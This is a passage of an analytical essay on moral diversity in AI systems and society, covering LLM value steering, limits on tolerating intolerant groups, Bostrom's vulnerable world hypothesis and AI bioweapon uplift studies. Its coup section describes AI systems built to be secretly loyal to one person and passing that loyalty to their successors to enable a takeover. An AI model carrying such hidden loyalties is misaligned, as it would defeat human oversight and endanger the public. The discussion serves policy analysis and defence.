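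In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) tested how well ten LLMs could be steered toward or away from 32 values. They instructed each model to answer 500 prompts as someone who held or rejected a value, either slightly or strongly. Grok-4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4 shifted most. Phi-4 and Claude Sonnet 4 shifted least, especially when told to reject benevolence or universalism. Someone worried about misuse might welcome that resistance.

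Instructions to express more or less conformity had little effect on the models. The models readily expressed more hedonism when instructed to, but were hard to steer toward less. When given instructions for five values at once, they mostly followed the strongest positive one, so they may misrepresent a community that tries to balance several values.

Conformity also gained less than other values in *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models* (2025), where naming the value in the prompt raised the overall score from 0.57 to 0.83. This gap is serious because many traditional communities care a great deal about conformity. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) found a different problem with changing a model's internal activity instead of its prompt: a shift along one cultural dimension consistently caused a shift along another.

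Language models predict a group's survey answers somewhat better from a description of its values than from its name alone. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues built value profiles for 22 American groups and used them to predict each group's most common answers. Across three models, accuracy was 51–57% with only a label and 56–59% with a profile, so the models were still wrong more than 40% of the time.

### When prompting fails

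Training can push a model so far towards one view that prompts no longer bring out the other. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained three models on everyday dilemmas, always rewarding one side of a cultural divide, such as individualism over collectivism. At first the models could follow either side on request, but as training continued, they increasingly gave the rewarded answer whatever the prompt asked for. This was mostly because they could no longer identify which of two answers was the collectivist one, not because they refused to give it.

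By the end, Llama 3.1 had lost nearly all of this ability. The researchers then gave it a little extra training in which it only had to match answers to descriptions of each side. Recognition and steering both recovered to over 90% on new questions, and the model largely kept its trained default. The two tasks were worded similarly, which may explain some of the recovery. Commercial training combines many aims, so commercial models have probably lost much less of this ability. A developer can apparently give a model a firm default and still keep it able to express other views.

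Developers can also control how often each view appears by default. Dierking and colleagues prove that the best compromise between ordinary training and a target mix gives each view a share proportional to

(share under ordinary training)^(1 − α) × (target share)^α

Here α runs from 0, where the target has no effect, to 1, where the result matches the target exactly. Suppose ordinary training would leave a minority view at 1% and the target is an even split between two views. The minority view gets 9% when α is 0.5 and 29% when α is 0.8. But a view with a target share of zero disappears, so the method protects only alternatives the developer has thought of.

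### Matching a population

Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a small Llama model on American survey results. On questions it hadn't seen, its average distance from the public's answers was 0.13, where 0 is a perfect match. The original model's average distance was 0.22 across the whole dataset. Training on answers from the game show *Family Feud* had the odd side effect of removing the model's creative abilities.

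Most countries have no survey data on most questions, so Wu, Chen and colleagues (*Demographic Pluralism*, 2026) had LLMs imagine several perspectives within each demographic group of a country and averaged the answers. Across 131 countries, this reduced error by 13% to 25% compared with an earlier method that used one model per broad community.

A model can match a population's overall opinion and still be badly wrong about the groups within it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an example with two equally large groups, in which 80% of the first and 20% of the second choose option A. A model that predicts 20% for the first and 80% for the second still gets the correct total of 50%, but it would mislead anyone who used it to learn what either group thinks.

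### National and community models

Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released the language model Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in 2025. They trained it from scratch on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of public text, roughly 40% of it in languages other than English. They published their training methods so outsiders can check or rebuild the model. Its developers wrote a charter for disputed questions, based on Swiss political traditions such as neutrality and consensus.

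AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, develops SEA-LION, a family of models for South-East Asian languages such as Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese. It trained the first version from scratch, but made later ones by further training Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen on regional text. This saves a lot of money, but the models may inherit values from companies in California or China.

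Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, collected more than 300 hours of speech from volunteers in 2018 and used it to build speech recognition for the Māori language. It controls the recordings and licenses them on terms meant to benefit Māori, so the community decides how the data is used. Speech recognition can help people keep using their language, although it doesn't express a moral outlook as a chatbot does.

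The main published tests of Apertus and SEA-LION cover language skills and regional knowledge. They don't establish whether either model's values differ measurably from those of the large commercial models, since a model could know Thai customs well and still give advice that reflects American values.

Some religious AI systems differ by design. Lehrer describes Magisterium AI, which keeps to Catholic teaching, and Rebbe.io, which uses only rabbinic sources. Rebbe.io will explain dietary law but won't recommend a kosher restaurant. Lehrer reports that Magisterium AI does not speculate, even on questions that divide the Church. This may suit its users, but it could make Catholic thought look more uniform than it is.

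### What developers publish about values

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models, describing the values it wants them to have. On questions such as abortion, where informed people disagree because their values differ, Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information and by default keep any opinion to itself. The constitution doesn't commit Claude to one theory of ethics, and it asks Claude to avoid flattening the world's diversity. When aims conflict, Claude should generally give priority to not undermining human oversight, because its own values may be flawed. This priority is also a hedge against value error, though it relies on the overseers having better values.

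OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI wanted models to describe the main views on moral questions without taking a side, except on clear violations of human rights such as slavery. The October 2026 revision is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and it means that models should serve what people value, within limits OpenAI sets, and ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of what people value. A model's answer to a contested question may therefore depend heavily on what the user asks for.

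*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) criticises the usual arrangement, in which a company writes one central document about a chatbot's character and hundreds of millions of people meet the same friendly assistant. This criticism is fair to the defaults, which reach everyone who doesn't ask for something else, but less fair to the documents, which leave room for users' instructions. The paper proposes showing users several personas side by side. That would be an easy way to make disagreement visible, but one model would typically produce all the personas, so they might share its mistakes.

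### Signs of false variety

Several companies can put their own brands on one base model and pass on the same faults. An outsider may notice that their products make the same unusual mistakes or all change on the day the base model changes.

Steering a model can produce stereotypes, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad labels hide differences among the people they describe. One sign of stereotyping is that a model's "rural" answers vary less than those of actual rural people. The reasons behind an answer also need checking, because *Whose Alignment?* (2026) found that models could reach similarly accurate decisions while differing greatly in how well they followed an organisation's values.

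Personalization can isolate people from disagreement. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that LLMs covered fewer viewpoints after a user revealed a belief. Each person could then hear mostly their own views, even if every view were available somewhere in society.

### Where models should agree

Dhingra (2026) argues in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* that the value of variety depends on the task. Someone with severe chronic pain should hear about a range of treatments, but every model should give the same facts about drug interactions and avoid suggesting a dangerous dose. Lehrer would also hold AI systems that perform surgery or engineering to their profession's ethical code, while leaving general chatbots free to differ within the law.

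Variety among AI systems is dangerous when it comes to the gravest harms, because someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs only one model that will help. Openly released models make this harder to prevent. But the rules that all models share can be narrow. A model can refuse to help plan an attack and still explain a moral view that most people find offensive. Dhingra warns that safety training can reduce the representation of minorities, so developers should check that it hasn't made lawful views harder to get from a model.

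### A short audit

A regulator or a large buyer could check a set of AI products in six steps:

1. Ask each supplier which base model it uses, who controls that model, and what further training the supplier has done.
2. Put about 200 questions that divide informed people to every product, in several languages, and compare the reasons as well as the answers.
3. Request answers from particular minority viewpoints, and have people who hold those views rate them.
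4. Repeat some questions after stating a belief, and see whether opposing views disappear.
5. Confirm that every product refuses a short list of seriously harmful requests.
6. Run the tests again after each major update.

The first two steps provide the data for counting independent models. Suppose a city's schools use ten chatbots equally often. Six run on base model A, three on B and one on C. If products on the same base give the same answers, the Simpson effective number of models is 1/(0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 1/0.46, or about 2.2.

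The three base models may also resemble each other. Suppose each test question has two options and any two of the base models agree on 75% of the questions. Random answers would agree on 50%, so the models are halfway between chance and complete agreement. The auditor can therefore set their similarity at 0.5. The ordinariness of A is then 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.80, and the same calculation gives 0.65 for B and 0.55 for C. The effective number falls to 1/(0.6 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.55) = 1/0.73, or about 1.37.

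So ten brands provide little more variety than one model. An eleventh chatbot built on base A would lower the number to 1.34, while one built on a completely unrelated base would raise it to 1.64.

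## Setting limits on tolerance of the intolerant

A society that preserves many value systems will preserve some whose followers want to suppress the others. If they succeed, the hedge is lost, so the society has to decide when to stop them. It also has to prevent the majority from calling every unpopular group intolerant, since the majority may be mistaken.

### Popper, Rawls and Marcuse

The philosopher Karl Popper described the paradox of tolerance in a footnote to *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He argued that if a society tolerates the intolerant without limit and won't defend itself against them, they will destroy the tolerant, and tolerance with them. People who cite the note often leave out his qualification that "suppression would certainly be unwise" as long as people can counter intolerant philosophies with argument and public opinion keeps them in check. He claimed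 a right to suppress such philosophies because their followers may reject all argument and answer it with "their fists or pistols".

At the end of the note, quoted in Open Inquiry's *The Limits of Toleration*, Popper goes further. He places any movement that preaches intolerance outside the law and wants to treat incitement to persecution as a crime like incitement to murder. Mounk argues in *Yes, You Do Have to Tolerate the Intolerant* that Popper did not advocate censorship. That reading fits the condition about argument better than the ending.

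Popper is right about movements whose members attack their critics, because argument can't protect those critics from violence. But his prediction that unlimited tolerance must destroy itself is too strong. Since *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), American governments may punish a call for violence only if the speaker intends to cause immediate lawless action and is likely to succeed. American Nazis have remained marginal even under this permissive rule.

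In section 35 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that an intolerant sect has no right to complain if others refuse to tolerate it, because people can complain only about breaches of principles they accept themselves. But he thought this alone doesn't justify suppressing the sect, and that others should restrict its freedom only when they sincerely and reasonably believe that their own security and the institutions of liberty are in danger.

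Rawls expected that members of an intolerant sect would gradually come to value the free institutions they lived under. He acknowledged that a sect might be strong enough to impose its will at once, or might grow too fast for this change to happen, and he offered no general solution for those cases. His test also depends on who judges the danger, because a frightened majority can be sincere and think itself reasonable.

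Marcuse would restrict intolerant movements much earlier. *Repressive Tolerance* (1965) argues that equal tolerance favours people who already have power, because they control the media and shape what everyone else finds reasonable. Marcuse would withdraw tolerance from movements that promote aggression, armament or racial and religious discrimination, and even from those that oppose extending public services such as medical care. In his view, Germany should have silenced the future Nazi leaders when they began campaigning, because the time between propaganda and action had become too short.

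Marcuse is right to complain about unequal voices, since dissenters can't correct much if nobody powerful hears them. But his remedy requires someone to know already which movements are progressive, and the hedge exists because nobody reliably knows that. In the 1830s, for example, several Southern states outlawed abolitionist writing on the ground that it would incite revolt. Marcuse's historical example of the Nazis is also weaker than it looks, because Germany did ban the party and jail Hitler after the failed putsch of 1923, though it lifted the ban in 1925.

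### Militant democracy and the German test

Karl Loewenstein, a lawyer who had left Nazi Germany for the United States, coined the term "militant democracy" in 1937. He argued that fascism was less a set of ideas than a technique for taking power, and that fascists used free speech and elections to gain it. He wanted democracies to respond with laws against private armies, political uniforms and, if necessary, whole parties, even though such laws restrict basic rights.

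West Germany built this idea into its 1949 constitution, the Basic Law. Either house of parliament or the federal government can apply for a ban on a party, but only the Federal Constitutional Court can impose one. According to Tageblatt's *Debatte über AfD-Verbot* (2026), the court has banned only two parties in 75 years, a successor to the Nazi Party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956. *A Vote of Confidence for the German Democratic Order* (Theil, 2017) explains that the first attempt to ban the far-right National Democratic Party (NPD) failed largely because the intelligence services had informants among its leaders.

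In 2017 the court refused a second application to ban the NPD. Its own summary, the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *No prohibition of the National Democratic Party of Germany* (2017), sets out the conditions for a ban:

1. The party's aims or its supporters' behaviour show that it wants to undermine or abolish the core of the constitution, which is human dignity, equal democratic participation and the rule of law.
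2. The party works towards this actively and systematically. Holding the views is not enough.
3. Specific and weighty evidence makes its success seem at least possible.

The NPD met the first two conditions because it wanted an authoritarian state for an ethnically defined people and was working systematically to get it. But it had fewer than 6,000 members, one seat in the European Parliament and no coalition partners, and in over fifty years it had never established itself in a state parliament. The judges unanimously found no sign that it would succeed. They dropped the 1956 standard, under which a court could ban a party even if it had no prospect of success in the foreseeable future. They left threats and violence by NPD supporters to the police and criminal courts.

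The third condition is close to Rawls's test and suits a hedge, because tolerating a party that can't win risks little. Its weakness is that it rules out a ban until the party is large, when a ban would take away the chosen party of much of the electorate. Germany has since adopted a milder penalty, amending its constitution so that the court can exclude extremist parties from public funding without banning them. Schuldt's *Mixed Signals of Europeanization* evaluates the amendment. The court used this penalty against the NPD, by then renamed Die Heimat, in 2024.

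### The AfD in 2026

The debate now concerns a much larger party, the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD). It won 43.8% of the vote in Saxony-Anhalt in September 2026. On 8 December the state parliament elected the AfD's candidate, Ulrich Siegmund, as premier, according to Xinhua's *AfD wins first German state premiership in Saxony-Anhalt* (2026). The AfD holds 39 of the 83 seats and Siegmund received 44 votes, so at least five members of other parties must have supported him in the secret ballot.

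The AfD would therefore be unlikely to escape a ban on the same grounds as the NPD. It is harder to establish whether the AfD as a whole is working to abolish the constitutional order. The federal domestic intelligence service classified it as confirmed right-wing extremist in May 2025, but in February 2026 a court in Cologne largely granted the party's request to suspend that classification. The newspaper Bayerische Staatszeitung reports that the main hearing is due to begin in March 2027. In Lower Saxony, however, a higher court let the state's stricter classification of the local AfD stand, according to the Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Beschwerde von niedersächsischer AfD gegen Hochstufung erfolglos* (2026).

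In August, more than 1,000 lawyers called for proceedings to ban the AfD, according to n-tv's *Über 1000 Juristen fordern Verbotsverfahren gegen die AfD* (2026). Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot* covers the debate since then. Two senior politicians, Cem Özdemir and Boris Pistorius, proposed acting only against the party's ethnic-nationalist wing, focusing on its branches in four eastern states. Hesse's premier, Boris Rhein, warned that a case could take years and still fail. The legal scholar Frauke Rostalski argued that a ban would damage trust in the state without resolving the issues that attract AfD voters. In a May poll, 47% of Germans opposed a ban and 38% supported one. After Siegmund's election, several states wanted to examine whether a case could succeed, according to MOZ's *Länder wollen AfD-Verbot prüfen* (2026).

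Germany's governments have also taken narrower steps. The state interior ministers used to decide unanimously, but 13 of the 16 can now outvote a minister who blocks a decision. The federal parliament passed a reform letting the authorities limit intelligence cooperation with a state if that cooperation would seriously endanger vital security interests. These measures limit what an AfD minister could do but still let people vote for the party, so they put much less of the hedge at risk than a ban would.

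### Separating beliefs from acts

Suppose a society has 20 independent value systems, and the followers of one would wipe out the other 19 if they took power. The society would lose one value system for certain by banning their belief, but none by stopping only the acts that would suppress the others, because the followers could still hold their belief, teach it and live by it. This suggests tolerating any value system as a belief and a way of life, and restricting acts that would remove other people's ability to hold theirs.

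Such acts include killing or expelling people, taking away their vote, closing their schools, cancelling elections, and arming a militia to do any of these things. Winning converts doesn't count, even though it can also make a value system disappear. If that happens, a society can fund the minority's schools or record its way of life, but it shouldn't silence the people who won the converts. The rule also applies to governments, so Oregon's attempt to force every child into public school would have broken it.

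The same numbers can be misused. If it would be too late to wait and stop the group's acts, even a 6% chance that the group would succeed seems to justify banning its belief, because the expected loss (6% of 19 value systems) is more than the one system a ban would remove. A government could claim a 6% risk for almost any large movement. It should therefore have to show, with evidence that a court can examine, that narrower measures would fail.

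The rule is hardest to apply to a group that plans to govern once it has a majority. In 1998 Turkey's Constitutional Court dissolved the Welfare Party, an Islamist party that had recently led the government, partly because its leaders had proposed separate legal systems for different religious communities. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the decision in 2003, holding that a state need not wait until such a party can carry out its plans. But the ban did not keep the party's people out of power. Former members founded the AKP, which won the 2002 election and went on to govern for more than two decades.

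Under the belief and act rule, a group may try to win an election and pass laws that reflect its religion, provided the losers keep their rights and can win the next election, but it may not plan to abolish that election. A constitution can provide some protection without banning anybody. Germany's Basic Law, for example, bars amendments that would weaken its principles of human dignity and democracy, however large the majority in favor.

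If an intolerant group grows through births, there is usually time to respond. A group with 1% of the population that doubles every 20 years, while everyone else's numbers stay constant, needs about 130 years to become a majority. In that time, its members may change their minds, as Rawls expected, and other people can strengthen the courts.

A group that is harsh only to its own members doesn't threaten outsiders' values, so the rule gives no reason to ban it. The state should still stop violence and confinement and protect the members' right to leave.

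The rule gives the wrong answer about suffering in minds that no one protects. Suppose a group settles beyond the reach of any government and creates digital minds that suffer, because its religion requires it. The rule permits this because everybody else can still hold their own values. A society also needs a limit that doesn't depend on the argument for hedging: nobody may create beings only to make them suffer, or keep any being in severe suffering it can't escape. On many moral views, factory farms already break that limit, so the majority would have to apply it to its own practices.

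People may also be wrong about which digital minds can suffer. Suffering can't be undone, but creating new minds can usually wait, so the earlier reasoning about irreversible choices supports not creating them on a large scale until people know more. Somebody would have to enforce the delay before the settlers left, and a power strong enough to do that could also impose its own values.

### How many harmless groups a test would catch

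Suppose 10 of 1,000 groups are dangerous. A test catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. It flags 9 dangerous groups and about 50 harmless ones, so only about 15% of the flagged groups are dangerous. It also misses one dangerous group.

Making the test more sensitive hardly helps. If it caught all 10 dangerous groups, it would flag about 60 groups, 50 of them harmless. Reducing the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% helps much more, because the test would then flag about 19 groups, 9 of them dangerous. If a second test with the original error rates were applied to the 59 flagged groups, about 11 would remain, 8 of them dangerous. This works only if the second test relies on different evidence, because two tests that use the same informants will mostly make the same mistakes.

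Whether to act on a flag depends on how much harm the action would prevent and how much it would cause. The 59 flagged groups include about 5.5 harmless ones for every dangerous one, so acting against all of them makes sense only if the harm prevented per dangerous group is more than 5.5 times the harm done to each harmless one. An interview or an audit easily meets that standard, but a ban that ends a community often won't, unless the dangerous groups could do enormous damage.

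The false alarms are also unlikely to be random. Officials tend to find unfamiliar groups threatening, and these groups are often the most likely to hold a view found nowhere else. Massachusetts hanged four Quakers between 1659 and 1661 because its leaders thought they endangered religion and public order. In 1688, Quakers wrote the Germantown protest against slavery. If every colony had treated Quakers as Massachusetts did, American abolitionists would have lost some of their earliest allies.

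### What advanced AI changes

Popper's condition assumes that public opinion can keep intolerant movements in check. AI could weaken that check by making persuasion easier. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 LLMs on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Extra training made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and the methods that increased persuasiveness also tended to reduce accuracy. But a movement's opponents can use the same models, so easier persuasion favours intolerant groups only if they have better access or fewer scruples.

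AI could also reduce a movement's need for followers. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that people who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and that AI systems could replace them. If so, Germany's third condition would become harder to apply. The court judged the NPD harmless partly by counting its members, seats and activists, but a small group that controlled enough armed machines might be more dangerous than a party with tens of thousands of members.

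There may also be less time to react. Soldiers take months to recruit and train, and some of them leak plans or refuse orders, while an AI system can be copied in minutes. Rawls's two exceptions, a sect that is already strong enough to impose its will and one that grows too fast to become tolerant first, would then become more common. This supports acting earlier, but against preparations to seize power rather than against opinions. A government can require anybody who controls armed robots or very capable AI systems to accept inspection, whatever they believe. It then doesn't have to guess which beliefs will lead to a coup, and a harmless sect with strange views has little to fear.

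Cheaper surveillance makes it tempting to monitor people's opinions instead. In December 2026 the state of Hesse proposed letting police use AI to analyse public data and identify trouble spots early, according to the Bayerische Staatszeitung. Such tools can find threats, but they also make it affordable to screen everyone. If a million people took the test above and 100 of them were dangerous, it would flag about 50,000 people, of whom only 90 would be dangerous.

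A majority could abuse each of these arguments. It could claim that a minority's propaganda is now too persuasive to answer, that the group's small size doesn't make it harmless, and that there is no time for a trial. The majority is also more likely to control the police, the data and the best AI systems, so it is often better placed than a sect to end other people's freedom. Emergency powers should therefore expire unless parliament renews them, and an independent court should see the evidence before a group loses any rights. The inspection rules for armed machines should also apply to the government's forces.

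Whoever designs these powers should also assume that their opponents will inherit them. Saxony-Anhalt's domestic intelligence service has classified the state's AfD as extremist since 2023. The service is part of the interior ministry, and the AfD now leads the government that controls the ministry.

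## Whether diversity gives dangerous groups their chance

A rule against suppressing other people's values works only if somebody can enforce it in time. If a group killed most of humanity in one attack, few people would be left to enforce it. The more value systems there are, the likelier it is that one of them produces a group capable of such an attack. If each independent value system has a 0.1% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is about 1% with ten systems and 63% with a thousand. The same arithmetic supported the earlier case for variety, since more value systems also make it likelier that somebody holds a moral insight the majority lacks.

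A group that wants mass destruction may still be unable to cause it. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect whose leader predicted an apocalyptic war, had money, land and trained scientists. Its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s apparently killed nobody. In March 1995 it released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands, but this was far short of the destruction it had hoped for. The danger of diversity therefore depends largely on whether technology gives the next such group the means that Aum lacked.

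### Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. So far people have drawn white balls (beneficial technologies) and grey ones (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Nuclear weapons were a grey ball because they need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have caused a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Governments could not have kept the secret for long or got rid of all glass and metal, and he thinks many cities would have been destroyed.

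His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

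- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security is at stake.
- People and states have a wide variety of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable to scenarios like easily made nuclear weapons, and warns against relying too much on governance.

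Moral diversity contributes less to the third feature than one might expect. Bostrom's residual includes people who want revenge, are delusional, hope to extort something, or just want to see what would happen. A society where everyone professed the same values would still contain such people. Unusual doctrines matter more when they attract an organised following, as Aum's did.

Reducing the number of people with destructive motives would also help surprisingly little. Bostrom estimates that halving it might cut this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. A new weapon might let one person kill a million people, or everyone. Suppose the number of attackers needed could lie anywhere in a thousandfold range, with each doubling equally likely. That range contains about ten doublings, so halving the number of potential attackers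 would prevent disaster in only about one case in ten. Even a brutal campaign for moral uniformity that removed half of them would therefore reduce the risk only slightly.

Bostrom considers four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world: restricting technology, changing people's motives, much more effective policing, and global governance. He finds the first two of limited use as general solutions. He argues that the other two would protect against most of the dangers he describes, but does not judge whether their benefits outweigh their risks.

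### Adding destroyers to the model

Forethought adds destroyers to its model of how many powerholders there should be. The model already included bodhisattvas, who pursue the correct values, and rivals, who compete with them for distant galaxies. A destroyer might set off a physical process that wrecks the universe, or start a race to seize space that wastes most of its resources. Some might threaten ruin only to extort concessions. In the model, the future is worth nothing if even one powerholder is a destroyer.

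Let s be the combined rate of bodhisattvas and rivals, d the rate of destroyers and N the number of powerholders. When these rates are small, the chance of having no destroyer is about e^(−dN), and the chance of having at least one bodhisattva or rival is about 1 − e^(−sN). So

expected value ≈ e^(−dN) × (1 − e^(−sN)) × (bodhisattvas' share of s)

More powerholders make the first factor smaller and the second larger. Their product is greatest when

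N = ln(1 + s/d)/s

The table uses the earlier example, in which 1 person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and 1 in 10,000 is a rival, so s is 2 in 10,000.

| Number of powerholders | No destroyers | 1 destroyer in a million | 1 destroyer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% | 8% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% | 16% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 45% | Under 0.01% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 18% | Almost zero |

If 1 person in 10,000 is a destroyer, the best number of powerholders is about 5,500, which gives an expected value of about 19%. If the rate is 1 in a million, the best number is about 26,500 and the expected value is about 48%.

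Forethought's "wild guess" is that between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million people are destroyers. Averaging over that range and its other estimates, Forethought finds that adding powerholders helps until there are about 10,000. Taken literally, the model would rule out sharing power with everyone, because even at the lowest rate, eight billion powerholders would include about 80 destroyers.

But the model assumes that one person can destroy everything and nobody can stop them, which Forethought considers rather unlikely. In its most plausible scenario, powerholders spread out through space and one of them prepares in secret. The others would very likely foresee this, and could refuse to let anyone leave the solar system without a verifiable commitment.

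Stopping destroyers also works much better than reducing the number of powerholders. If 1 in 10,000 people is a destroyer but the others can stop 99% of them, only 1 in a million is a destroyer who would succeed, and the best possible expected value rises from 19% to 48%.

### When one faction can take everything

A small ruling group probably contains no destroyers, but it can end moral diversity without destroying anything else. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes three developments that could let one person or a few seize a state. First, the AI systems that replace soldiers and officials could obey only the head of state. Second, the head of an AI company could build systems secretly loyal to her and have them build the same loyalty into their successors, until an army deployed some of them. Third, a few executives and officials could keep the most capable AI for themselves and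 use it to plan a takeover, design weapons or hack into military systems. Plotters might not need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

Very few people want to destroy civilisation, but someone who does needs a weapon to work only once and doesn't have to win allies, hold territory or survive. Ambition is enough to motivate a coup, and it is common, but the plotter has to stay stronger than everyone who might resist. History records hundreds of successful coups and no successful attempt to destroy civilisation, although a successful attempt might have left nobody to record it.

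Wide access to powerful technology helps destroyers but makes a coup harder. Forethought argues that if everybody had the same AI capabilities, different groups could keep each other in check. Precautions against destroyers can therefore make a coup more likely. Developers will probably keep superhuman hacking and weapons design from the public for safety reasons, which could leave only a few insiders able to use them. A government might also merge competing AI projects to keep terrorists and rival states out, which could give the leaders of the merged project an opportunity for a coup that nobody had before.

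Forethought recommends that developers share their strongest capabilities with several independent bodies, that armies buy AI from more than one supplier, and that nobody be able to command enough military AI systems to stage a coup. This is a sensible compromise, because a dozen institutions can check each other without millions of people having access to dangerous tools. But if two suppliers build on the same base model, their systems could both inherit the same secret loyalty.

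### How much AI helps small groups

Most of the evidence on whether AI gives small groups new ways to cause harm concerns biological weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired with guidance from more than 100 experts, reviews evidence published before December 2025. It found that AI systems matched or exceeded experts on many tests of relevant knowledge, but that it was still very uncertain how much this raised the real risk.

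The developers' assessments were similarly cautious. In 2025 OpenAI activated extra safeguards for GPT-5 Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as a precaution, without "definitive evidence" that they were needed. Anthropic did the same for Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached a dangerous threshold. Google DeepMind added safeguards after Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered an early warning. None of these companies had shown that a novice could make a weapon with its model, but they could no longer confidently say that their models would not help.

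Experiments with novices have given conflicting results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with LLMs were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices with only the internet. The novices with LLMs also beat experts on three of the four problem sets with expert scores.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a trial in a real laboratory for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that modelled a dangerous skill. About 5% of those with LLMs completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet, a difference that was not statistically significant.

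The LLM users did tend to get further through the intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial could not rule out a substantial benefit.

The trial is also weak evidence about the models available at the end of 2026. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given them wrong advice. Some newer models get the same questions right. Lack of practical skill was therefore only part of what held the novices back, and *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) warns against relying on that lack of skill for security. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase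 Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) had already argued that existing models could guide a motivated user. Even so, a model's success on a test does not show that its user could carry out a successful attack, and *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) concerns how large the gap between the two is.

AI may help people with some expertise more than it helps novices. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five worrying cases in which scientists had used Claude for biological research, according to Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026). If experts gain most, a group like Aum, which recruited scientists, is a greater concern than a lone fanatic. There would also be fewer potential attackers, so checks on laboratories and their staff could do more good. If novices gain most, those checks would miss many potential attackers.

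### Limiting means, building defences or watching everyone

Limits on dangerous materials reduce diversity only slightly, as do inspections of armed robots, because both apply to everyone, whatever their beliefs. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders, and laboratories can check the backgrounds of people who handle dangerous material. Bostrom would have a few closely monitored companies make DNA for customers, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it.

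ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a policy analysis that proposes nine layers of defence. According to the analysis, limits on information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but stopping a state programme depends mostly on deterrence by other countries. Several layers can be much stronger than one if they fail independently. Three safeguards that each stop 80% of attempts would then let only 0.8% through, but 20% would get through if the same trick defeated all three.

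Limits on means would fail against a weapon made from widely available materials, like the glass and batteries in Bostrom's example. They also leave the dangerous means with governments and licensed companies, so somebody has to inspect those governments and companies too.

Defensive technology does not reduce diversity. Cleaner indoor air, faster detection of outbreaks, better vaccines and antiviral drugs that work against many viruses would protect people from any attacker and from natural epidemics. Bostrom recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that the protection arrives first. Governments have good reason to pay for this even if they think an attack is unlikely. But defences can take many years to build, and there may never be a good defence against some weapons.

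Watching everyone could stop some attacks that the other remedies miss. In Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon" scenario, everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings, and if it detects something suspicious, an official reviews them and can send a drone or the police. Bostrom calculates that this would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. He adds that there might be only hours or days of warning of a new danger, so a government might have to build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused.

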